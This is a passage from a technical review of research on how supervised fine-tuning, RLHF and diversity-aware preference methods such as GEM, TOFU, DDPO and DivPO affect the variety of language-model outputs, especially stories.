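Kirk and colleagues tested each model on prompts unlike those it had been trained on. They gave the summarisation models news articles, and gave the instruction models a mixed set of requests called AlpacaEval and a harder set called Sequential Instructions. Each request in the harder set has several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War and then explaining its outcome. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

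RLHF beat SFT at both summarising and following instructions, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarising but did worse at following instructions. Performance fell by similar amounts for all three methods when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, or from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. The exception was Sequential Instructions, where RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's.

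Human judgements supported RLHF's advantage on news less than GPT-4's did. In a small check, two people compared each model's summaries with the references for 25 posts and 25 news articles. For posts, they preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 48% of the time and the SFT model's 40% of the time. For news articles, both figures were 30%. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary for 24% of the same articles and the SFT summary for 8%.

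### RLHF also reduced variety

For the diversity tests, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 1. In the charts for LLaMA, RLHF gave much lower per-prompt diversity than SFT in wording (EAD) and meaning (Sentence-BERT). The two methods did not differ meaningfully on the natural language inference (NLI) measure, which counts contradictions and implications.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with five sizes of OPT, another family of Meta models, using best-of-64 instead of best-of-16. They published exact scores, and the table gives those for two sizes, each averaged over three versions of the training data.

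| OPT model | Measure | SFT, per prompt | RLHF, per prompt | SFT, across prompts | RLHF, across prompts | Best-of-64, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | EAD | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.3B | Sentence-BERT | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | NLI | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 6.7B | EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6.7B | Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
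| 6.7B | NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The largest OPT model trained with RLHF wrote almost the same summary every time it was given the same prompt, even with random sampling at temperature 1. Its per-prompt EAD was 0.07. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, because only one copy would contribute new words. Unlike LLaMA, the OPT models also lost diversity on the NLI measure.

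RLHF reduced variety across prompts much less than within each prompt. It lowered the 1.3B model's Sentence-BERT score from 0.73 to 0.68 and made no difference to the 6.7B model on any of the three measures. Kirk and colleagues see the small loss across prompts as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards the same kind of text whatever the prompt. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the loss within each prompt. Summaries of different posts must differ because the posts do, but a prompt such as "Write a story" leaves almost everything to the model, so the same tendency could reduce variety much more in stories.

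### The reward model and the optimiser

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the use of a reward model cannot fully explain RLHF's loss of variety across prompts. If the reward model had reduced variety simply by scoring one style of summary higher than others, best-of-16 should have had a similar effect, because it always returns the summary that the reward model scores highest. But in LLaMA, best-of-16's across-prompt diversity was at least as high as SFT's on EAD and Sentence-BERT.

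This leaves the larger, per-prompt loss of variety unexplained, because they measured best-of-16 only across prompts. Best-of-16 also changes the model's output less than RLHF can. However much higher the reward model scores one summary than the others, the KL divergence between best-of-16 and the model it samples from cannot exceed ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. PPO has no such limit, and only the KL penalty discourages it from moving further. So the comparison doesn't show whether PPO reduces variety because of how it optimises or because it optimises harder.

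Kirk and colleagues also tried to preserve variety by increasing the penalty. They trained LLaMA with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, expecting higher values to keep it closer to the more varied SFT model. Instead, higher values reduced per-prompt diversity and generally made the summaries worse. This is odd, because with a large enough penalty the best policy is the SFT model itself. The training process may therefore have contributed to the loss of diversity, separately from the objective. Kirk and colleagues did not find the reason.

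### From summaries to stories

Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable to RLHF for tasks that need varied output, such as story generation. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it on stories. Summarisation, which they did test, leaves little room for invention beyond emphasis and wording, whereas two good stories can have different characters and plots.

Their SFT summariser is still useful evidence about single-reference training. It was trained for one pass over many thousands of posts by many different people, with one summary per post. Under these favourable conditions, the 6.7B OPT model's summaries of a single post were almost as varied in wording (EAD 0.79) as its summaries across 500 posts (0.87). The comparison slightly overstates the relative variety for a single post, because EAD tends to fall as the amount of text grows. Even so, training on one reference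 per prompt clearly didn't make the model repeat one wording. It is unknown whether its summaries varied as much in content as human ones, because the data contained only one human summary per post.

On the instruction task, which is closer to how people use chatbots, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites both this null result and the loss in summarisation. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures, which were designed for short texts, did not work well on long answers. They add that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores. For EAD, however, extra length should have made the RLHF model look less varied, so it should not have hidden a loss of diversity.

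Another possible explanation is that the AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those answers were already uniform, the SFT model would have learned to produce similarly uniform ones, and RLHF would have had less variety left to remove.

Kirk and colleagues also did not compare the diversity of the SFT models with that of the base models. RLHF can remove most of the variety in an SFT model even if SFT has already removed a lot. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) included a base model, OLMo 2 7B, and found that diversity fell at every later stage. It also reports that Kirk and colleagues' diversity results could not be replicated directly because too few samples were public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that the loss during SFT depends on how broad the training data are.

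### Token probabilities and finished answers

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of models under controlled conditions to measure the effect of each post-training step separately. A version of the abstract titled *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that they compared these models with some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also cites the common complaint that ChatGPT seemed to know only a handful of jokes.

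O'Mahony and colleagues measured both token-level prediction diversity, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, and output diversity, which is how much its finished answers differ. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The abstracts give no effect sizes and do not specify which kind each stage changes more, so the finding does not show whether SFT or reward training is worse for stories. It does mean that results for one kind of diversity cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

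Two models can have the same token entropy even if one writes a wider variety of endings. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model chooses evenly among ten endings for the lost-key story but always words each ending in the same way. A second model always has Mara find the key under the mat, but chooses evenly among ten ways of describing it. Both choose among ten equally likely options, which gives an entropy of 2.3 nats. If each ending is 20 tokens long, both average 0.115 nats per token.

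Entropy can even rise as the variety of endings disappears. If the second model had 20 ways of describing the doormat instead of ten, its entropy would be ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which is higher than the entropy of the model with ten different endings. Post-training that turned the first model into this one would appear to increase token-level diversity, but a reader who asked for several stories would get the same ending every time.

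## From 2024: does the supervised training loss itself reduce variety?

From 2024, several groups compared fine-tuned models with the base models they came from, which Kirk and colleagues had not done. Some also kept the prompts and reference answers fixed and changed only the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. If another loss function keeps more variety with the same references, then the drop in variety is not an inevitable result of training on one reference per prompt.

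### What cross-entropy does to the words a writer did not choose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in what cross-entropy does at each token. Take the example from section 1, in which a model continues "the key lay under the" with probabilities of 0.70 for *mat*, 0.20 for *snow* and 0.10 for *piano*. Suppose the demonstration says *snow*. One step of SFT changes the raw score of each word j by a small learning rate multiplied by

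qⱼ − pⱼ

where pⱼ is the model's probability for the word, and qⱼ is 1 for the word in the demonstration and 0 for all others. The score of *snow* rises by 0.80 units, while *mat* loses 0.70 and *piano* loses 0.10. Every word that the writer did not choose loses score in proportion to its probability, however well it would have fitted.

Li and colleagues give the example of "I like coffee". Training on this sentence lowers the score of *tea*, which would have made an equally good sentence. They also object that the process has no natural end, because another pass over the same sentence will raise the demonstrated word's probability as long as it is below 1.

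This second objection holds for one sentence on its own, but other demonstrations may contain the other words. If 70% of writers choose *mat*, 20% *snow* and 10% *piano*, the changes cancel out on average once the model's probabilities match those shares, as the derivation in section 2 implies. Li and colleagues accept that the problem is less serious in pretraining, where the data are vast, but argue that SFT datasets are too small and narrow to supply the missing alternatives.

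### GEM

Their remedy, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), grew out of a rule for adjusting word scores. If the model's most probable word differs from the word in the demonstration, the rule moves some score from the first to the second and leaves all the others alone. It stops when the demonstrated word becomes the most probable. In the example, *mat* loses score to *snow*, *piano* keeps its own, and training on this sentence ends when *snow* overtakes *mat*. Greedy decoding would then produce the writer's word, *snow*, but sampling could still produce the others.

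The working version of GEM is more gradual. It replaces pⱼ in the formula above with pⱼ^(β), the model's probability for the word at temperature β, where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the simple rule. The "game" in the name is between the language model and a second distribution that determines which words should lose score. For any given language model, the optimal second distribution is exactly p^(β), so GEM doesn't need to train a second network.

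The table shows how the scores change if the demonstration says *mat*, which is already the most probable word.

| Word | Model's probability | Change under cross-entropy | Change under GEM, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| snow | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| piano | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

GEM reinforces the favourite less than a third as strongly, and takes correspondingly less from its rivals.

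Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. When they drew repeated samples from Llama 3.1 8B, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 points in writing code, and it often needed only half as many samples to match cross-entropy's performance. GEM also reduced the "alignment tax", the damage that post-training does to existing abilities, by 83%. The more varied samples were therefore also useful, at least for tasks where a person or program can pick out the best one.

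Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM has a simpler description. Its loss at each token is

L_GEM = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ^(β) log pᵢ

with p^(β) treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Differentiating with respect to the raw score of word j gives pⱼ^(β) − qⱼ. Now compute ordinary cross-entropy from the probabilities at temperature β, and multiply it by β:

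L = −β Σ qᵢ log pᵢ^(β)

The derivative of log pᵢ^(β) is (1 − pⱼ^(β))/β when i = j and −pⱼ^(β)/β otherwise. The two factors of β cancel, which again gives pⱼ^(β) − qⱼ. GEM is therefore cross-entropy training at a low temperature, followed by sampling at a normal temperature.

With unlimited data, GEM would make p^(β), rather than p, match the writers' shares. If those shares are 70%, 20% and 10% and β is 0.5, the model's own probabilities would be 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. These are the same as in section 1 for sampling at temperature 2, and they make *piano* twice as common as it was among the writers. A GEM model can therefore be more varied in experiments than a cross-entropy model, even if the cross-entropy model has copied the writers' variety perfectly. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops well before this limit, so in practice GEM does not give the same model as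 cross-entropy with a higher sampling temperature.

### Neglect of rare patterns, and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop in variety during SFT to two causes. A model may neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, such as the few stories in which the key sinks into a lake. It may also forget possibilities it learned in pretraining that are absent from the fine-tuning data. They regard GEM as a way to reduce forgetting, because it takes less probability from words outside the demonstration.

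To address neglect, they tried focal loss, which computer vision researchers developed for datasets where some classes are rare. It multiplies the cross-entropy of the demonstrated word by (1 − p)^γ, so a word that the model already predicts well contributes little to the loss. With γ = 3, the setting they chose, the gradient is 1.13 times its usual size for a word with a probability of 0.2, and 0.004 times for a word with a probability of 0.9. Their own method, TOFU (tempered focal loss), applies this weighting to GEM's gradient, with β = 0.8.

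They then fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with one answer each. Every run made a single pass through the data and trained a small set of added weights, a cheaper substitute for changing the whole network. For the story test, the models received the first four sentences of 100 five-sentence stories and had to finish them. A second test used 129 short, general requests. The models wrote ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1, with a limit of 64 tokens, and another language model rated their quality from 0 to 5. These are the results for OLMo-2-13B, with Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means more varied:

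| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Cross-entropy doubled the overlap between story endings and more than tripled it between answers to the short prompts. Overlap also rose for the other models, except on stories for Qwen-3-8B, where it fell slightly from 24.9 to 22.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to earlier post-training. Even without an instruction, the supposed base model tended to reason step by step before answering, so its overlap on stories was already high before cross-entropy training. On the short prompts, its overlap rose from 31.5 to 44.9.

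The base model's lower quality scores suggest that some of its variety was worthless, and a model must lose that part as it learns to stay on topic. But GEM and TOFU brought the story endings back to about the base model's level of overlap while losing only 0.2 points of quality. If the judge is reliable, most of the extra overlap under cross-entropy was therefore not needed to write a coherent ending. A fourth loss function, λ-PR, lowered the overlap to 3.9, but its quality score of 3.0 was below the base model's, so overlap alone is not enough to compare the loss functions.

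The ranking was similar on NoveltyBench, which measures variety in substance rather than wording. Of ten answers from the OLMo model, 6.5 were distinct after cross-entropy training, 8.1 after GEM and 8.3 after TOFU. When Mistral-12B was asked ten times for a funny joke, the cross-entropy version gave one about scientists distrusting atoms three times and one about a chicken at a séance four times. The TOFU version gave a much wider range of jokes, but some made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

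The experiment gives stronger evidence that variety drops than it does for the two proposed causes. Focal loss and GEM both improved variety, and Klypa and Cherednichenko take the first result as support for neglect and the second as support for forgetting. But focal loss also stops training from making confident predictions even more confident, and GEM also protects words that are rare in the fine-tuning data. Either method could therefore help even if only one of the causes were real. A test of forgetting would need to track particular plots that the base model could write but that were missing from the demonstrations.

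### Longer answers

Fine-tuning also changes how long answers are, and *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) argues that most comparisons ignore this. The study compared official base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, drawing 100 stories for each of 100 prompts. The effective number of choices per token fell by 48% for Qwen3-8B, 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for Gemma 3 12B. Entropy summed over the whole story fell by 64% for Llama, hardly changed for Qwen and rose by 29% for Gemma.

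The Gemma result comes from longer stories. Its averages imply about 330 tokens per story before tuning and 1,120 after, so the tuned model chose far more tokens, each from fewer options. As section 3 explained, most of that entropy comes from wording, not plot. Cheng and colleagues found less variety of meaning after tuning for a given length and entropy per token, but their tuned models had also been through preference training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. Length is unlikely to explain the Alpaca results. Answers there were capped at 64 tokens, and raising the cap to 512 didn't change the ranking of cross-entropy, GEM and TOFU.

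### Larger models and narrower data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, claim that the drop in variety grows with model size. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label eight features of each story in one word each, including the setting, genre and main character's name. They measured variety as the average entropy of these labels. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger official instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones.

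Those official models had been through more than SFT, so the trend might come from a later stage. Springer and colleagues also trained three models from scratch and gave them SFT alone, on about 940,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection:

| Model size | Base model | After SFT | Drop | After annotation-anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
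| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

SFT clearly reduced variety at every size. But the drop was smaller at 2.5B than at 1B, and the largest model was as varied after SFT as the smallest. The evidence for the claim about size therefore comes mainly from the official models, and the claim remains unproven for SFT alone.

The last column shows their remedy. They reason that SFT teaches a model both how to write a good answer about a given subject and which subjects to choose, and that only the first is wanted. So they add short tags, such as a topic, a location or a character's name, to the pretraining texts, and the model learns to write these tags before each passage. The SFT demonstrations also come with tags, but the tags hardly count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write answers that fit the tags, while still choosing tags much as it did in pretraining. When a user asks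 for a story, the model first writes some tags, perhaps Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, and then a story to match.

At 2.5B this closed about 85% of the gap between SFT and the base model. But the method needs the tags from the start. When Springer and colleagues applied it to a 1B model with ordinary pretraining, it scored 7.06, not much above plain SFT's 6.64. Strangeness also raises label entropy. One of their sample stories opens with a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field, and then the cities "grew strange".

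Their most useful experiment for this question varied the demonstrations and kept the loss function the same. They took two million short stories by GPT-4o-mini whose topics were known, and built training sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics equally. They then fine-tuned the 2.5B model on each set. The SFT model's stories were more varied in topic when its training set was. The number of training stories stayed the same, so the narrower output must have come from the narrower data.

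They also found that models trained on more SFT examples from Tülu 3 wrote less varied stories. If the models had memorised an answer for each prompt, more prompts should have increased variety, as explained in section 2. The result fits better with models learning the narrow patterns in their demonstrations more accurately. It isn't decisive, because more examples also meant more training steps away from the base model.

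### Comparing outputs with the training texts

Comparing a model's output with the texts it learned from is a more direct test of whether cross-entropy reduces variety. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, call output "generative monoculture" when it is narrower than the available training data. One example is a model that writes only positive reviews of books that readers disagreed about.

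One answer per prompt cannot show how varied the answers should be (section 2). Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, address this by pooling many prompts. They pair each prefix with its continuation and count two pairs as similar only if both the prefixes and the continuations are similar. They compute the entropy of the pairs, as in the Vendi score, and subtract the entropy of the prefixes alone. The difference is the variety in the continuations that the prefixes do not explain, and one continuation per prefix is enough to estimate it.

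They applied this to base models whose pretraining data are public. The exponential of the score was 297 for OLMo's own continuations, sampled at random without restriction, and 339 for the real ones. The figures were 242 and 263 for Pythia, and 239 and 260 for GPT-Neo. Greedy decoding widened the gaps. These continuations were two to four tokens long, but the models also scored lower than the real text with continuations of 16 to 64 tokens. With a 32-token prefix and a 64-token continuation, for example, the figures for OLMo were 564 and 585.

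Training on a very large and varied collection of texts thus still left the models somewhat less varied than their data. This measure depends on embeddings, however, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Ott and colleagues found that samples from a translation model varied more than human translations, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier findings that entropy per token rises as a model's text gets longer, because errors accumulate. These findings need not conflict, since a model can produce improbable words, which raises the entropy, and still cover fewer subjects than human writers do.

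Rosmine's blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) reports both faults in fine-tuned models. Rosmine took 185,000 web texts, had a language model write a prompt for each, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the pairs, and compared their output with 2,000 human texts that the models had not seen. At temperature 0.7, 53% of the 14B model's texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of the human texts. At temperature 1, this fell to 16%, but 36% of the model's texts contained stray characters from other languages, compared with 0.1% of the human texts. No temperature made the model's texts match the human texts on both measures.

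Rosmine also measured maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses embeddings to compare two collections of texts:

MMD² = (average similarity within the first) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

This measure is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. Across many settings, the best SFT result at 14B was 0.037. Training on the whole dataset instead of half brought no improvement. A new method, which the post calls Distribution Fine Tuning, reached 0.018. On Self-BLEU between answers to different prompts, SFT at temperature 0.9 scored 0.079, the new method 0.063 and human writers 0.061.

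Each prompt had one reference text, but these texts came from many different web authors, so the post is a rare test of SFT on data that doesn't come from one narrow writer. SFT still fell short of the human texts. However, Rosmine started from models that had already been through post-training, because the base models followed the prompts too poorly, and Qwen-3-8B shows that patterns from earlier training can survive further fine-tuning. Most prompts also included an outline of the answer, so the models had less to invent than if they had been asked for a story. The new method is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check how it gets closer to the human texts or whether it would work for fiction.

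### One reference, or one writer?

None of these studies varied the number of references per prompt, so none measured the effect of having only one. The Alpaca experiments also share a problem with the AlpacaFarm models in section 3, which is that all the answers came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model.

The doubling of Self-BLEU under cross-entropy therefore has at least two possible explanations. If ten endings by text-davinci-003 for the same story would also have scored about 24, the cross-entropy model copied its teacher correctly, and GEM and TOFU made their models more varied than the teacher. If the teacher's endings would have scored 12, cross-entropy training lost half of the teacher's variety by this measure. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared their models with the base model but not with the teacher, so their results fit either explanation.

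They repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from several models, and found a similar result. Cross-entropy raised OLMo's story score from 12.3 to 24.0. This makes the habits of one teacher a less likely explanation. However, they kept only the highest-rated answer to each prompt, and choosing demonstrations by rating can narrow them (section 3).

Klypa and Cherednichenko trained their models for one pass, as did Springer and colleagues, so the models saw each answer only once. This is evidence against memorisation, the main way single references could do harm on their own. The experiment with story topics shows directly that narrow demonstrations produce narrow output. Uniform references are therefore the more likely cause of most of the drop, though the shortfall that Wu and Farnia found in pretraining suggests that better references would not remove the whole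 drop.

The experiments with GEM and TOFU show that a model can learn from one answer per prompt and still finish stories with about as much variety of wording as its base model and nearly the quality that cross-entropy achieves. They don't test whether several answers per prompt would do better. Testing that would require sampling ten stories per prompt from the same writer, then training one model on all ten and another on only one of them, for the same number of steps.

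## From 2025: training creative writing on several answers per prompt

Klypa and Cherednichenko changed the loss function but kept the reference answers the same. From 2025, other researchers changed the answers instead. Some gave each prompt several stories or favoured the unusual ones, and others took answers from a base model or published books. These experiments come closer to testing whether single references reduce variety, though most changed more than one thing at a time.

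### Weighting a story by how unusual it is

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used WritingPrompts, the Reddit collection from section 2. Their training set had 421,330 stories, averaging about 500 words each, for 95,805 prompts. Every prompt had at least two stories and one had 500, but at least half had exactly two. Chung and colleagues used Reddit users' votes to pair a better story with a worse one for the same prompt.

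They then calculated each story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. Of the three lost-key stories in section 1, A and B end at a doormat and C ends in a lake. Suppose the distance between their embeddings is 0.2 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. They rescaled the deviations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, then multiplied them by a constant that made them add up to the number of stories.

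| Story | Deviation | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Mara, doormat) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B (Tom, doormat) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C (lake) | 0.65 | 1 | 2.5 |

If a prompt has only two stories, each is the same distance from the other, so both get a weight of 1. The weighting therefore made no difference for at least half of the prompts.

The weights go into the DPO loss. For a prompt x with a preferred story y_w and a rejected story y_l, the ordinary loss is

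L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w | x) / p_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log [p_θ(y_l | x) / p_SFT(y_l | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, p_SFT is the model after SFT, and β controls how far the trained model can move from it. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred story more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were after SFT. Diversified DPO (DDPO) multiplies this loss by the weight of the preferred story. For stories A and C, that weight is 2.5 if readers preferred C and 0 if they preferred A.

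Chung and colleagues did the same with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which starts from the base model and combines SFT and preference training in one loss:

L_ORPO = −log p_θ(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)] )

The odds are p/(1 − p), and λ sets the importance of the preference term. The diversified version, DORPO, multiplies both terms by the weight. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, so DORPO is partly SFT in which unusual demonstrations count for more.

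With this weighting, the model is no longer trained to match the mixture of stories that people wrote. If A, B and C were the only data, ordinary SFT would train the model to give each a probability of one third, while the weighted SFT term would train it to give them 0%, 17% and 83%. Over many prompts, the weighting should increase variety if most writers choose the same plot, because it reduces that plot's share.

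Chung and colleagues tried weights based on meaning, on style, and on both. The combined version multiplies the square roots of the two rescaled deviations, and this can give odd results when there are few stories. Suppose that C has the most unusual plot but the least unusual style. Its combined weight is then 0. A's weight is also 0 because A has the least unusual plot, so B gets the full weight of 3 even though it shares its plot with A.

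### Comparison with human stories and GPT-4o

Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then generated four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. They measured variety as the average distance between the four stories' embeddings. To measure quality, they trained a reward model to predict Reddit votes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real votes.

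GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other official chat models scored high on quality and low on variety. Human stories scored lower on quality but were far more varied. The best new model, a Llama trained with DDPO on both meaning and style, was close to the human stories in variety of meaning and slightly below them in variety of style. When GPT-4o was prompted to make each story unlike its earlier ones, it scored only slightly higher on quality than this Llama and was still less varied than any of the models Chung and colleagues trained.

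One test prompt was the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt, three in a new king or heir and one in a newly promoted manager. The DDPO model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories are much more varied, but judging by their one-sentence summaries, two have little to do with the prompt.

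The automatic scores are biased toward DDPO, because the same embedding models supplied both the training weights and the measure of variety. The human evaluation avoids this problem. Five members of the research team compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the DDPO set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. However, a more varied set is also more likely to contain one story that a judge likes. Against ordinary DPO, they judged the DDPO set more varied in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, but their agreement on this was low. They read summaries rather than full stories, so they could judge plots but not prose.

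Models trained with SFT alone wrote more varied stories than the official chat models, but less varied ones than people did. Every prompt had at least two stories by people, so having only one reference cannot explain this gap. Part of it may come from sampling. Chung and colleagues allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step and cut off the least likely of those, which removes rare choices even from a model that has learned them correctly.

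### Fewer stories per prompt

Chung and colleagues also limited the number of stories per prompt. With most limits, DDPO was more varied than ordinary DPO and had about the same quality. With a limit of four stories, its quality score fell below DPO's. They suspected that too many pairs had a weight of zero. Among four stories with different deviations, at least one always has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from a quarter or more of the stories when they are the preferred ones. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but lost some of the variety. Choosing the stories with the most votes also improved quality but reduced variety somewhat.

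This test shows how many stories the weighting needs, but not the effect of training on a single reference per prompt. A lower limit on stories per prompt also reduced the total number of stories. The test could not include a version with one story per prompt, because DPO needs at least two answers and deviation is only informative with at least three.

### Testing the weighting again

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos got much worse results from DDPO in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on their own data, then generated ten stories for each of 100 prompts. The average distance between stories was 0.236, compared with 0.125 for the official chat model and 0.297 for human stories. But only 1.7% of the DDPO model's stories were complete, and about 60% contained comments that were not part of the story. Human raters gave its stories 1.8 out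 of 5 for quality.

The raters also saw less variety than the embeddings suggested. They gave DDPO 2.95 out of 5 for diversity and another method, DQO, 2.82, although the embedding distance between DQO's stories was only 0.135. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people give less credit for variety when the stories are bad.

Chung and colleagues' judges may have been so much more favorable because they read summaries, which can make an unfinished story look complete. The weighting may not be the main reason for the unfinished stories, since the share of complete stories also fell from 73% to 11% when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the same model on books without any weighting.

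This training on books was the first step of their own method, and it raised the average distance from 0.125 to 0.174. Some of the gain may have come from weaker instruction tuning rather than from the books. They trained the base model and then added back only 60% of the changes that had turned it into a chat model, and adding back more reduced variety. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for spreading its stories over different genres, styles, tones and names, but only if the stories met a minimum standard of quality. The human raters gave the final model 4.0 for quality and 3.9 for diversity.

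### Adding novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weighting beyond variety. In their method, CrPO, the weight of a preferred answer is

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the λs set the importance of each part. Surprise is high when another language model finds the answer improbable. Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the words of an answer are with the usual figure for answers to the same prompt. A difference in either direction counts, so an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning would also score as novel.

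The training answers came from people taking creativity tests, such as thinking of new uses for an object or inventing a metaphor, and raters scored each answer for creativity. After ordinary DPO on about 42,000 pairs of these answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-4o on automatic measures of novelty, diversity and surprise. Most of the weighted versions did even better. In 320 comparisons on sentence completion, a task not in the training data, people found the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline, including ordinary DPO.

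The success of ordinary DPO suggests that much of the improvement came from the human answers and ratings, and less from the weights. The SFT model, which learned from about 5,300 of the human answers, had the lowest quality on the creativity tests but the highest on NoveltyBench. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that the CrPO models more often wrote toxic or unsafe answers, even when nobody had asked for them.

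### DivPO: rare good answers against common poor ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss but changes how answers are paired. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then pairs the rarest of the good answers with the most common of the poor ones, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst.

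Suppose a model's lost-key stories score from 0 to 10 and ρ is set to 30%. Stories that score 7 or more count as good, and those that score 3 or less count as poor. The preferred story might then be one about a frozen lake that scored 7.5, even if a doormat story scored 10. The rejected story would be a typical doormat story from the poor group. At ρ = 0, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, uncommon words, or a rating from another language model.

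In the first test, the model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10% of its people Astrid. Over 10,000 attempts, the share of valid answers with a different name, city or job averaged 20% after DPO and about 45% after DivPO.

The same test is not good evidence that SFT on many answers to a single prompt reduces variety. SFT on Llama's own valid answers lowered the average share of different items from 24% to 17%, but this share, like distinct-n, falls as the total grows. Fewer than half of the original model's attempts were in the required format, compared with nearly all of them after SFT. The published percentages imply that the number of different first names rose from about 1,400 before SFT to 2,200 after it.

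Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO increased story diversity by 74.6% compared with DPO. That figure comes from a task in which the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. The DivPO lists contained 58 different words.

To produce full stories, they gave these lists to the original chat model, which wrote a paragraph from each. Sixteen paragraphs contained an average of 814 different words with lists from DivPO, 708 with lists from DPO and 766 with lists from the chat model itself. DivPO's advantage over DPO had shrunk to 15%. None of these figures measures how much the plots differed.

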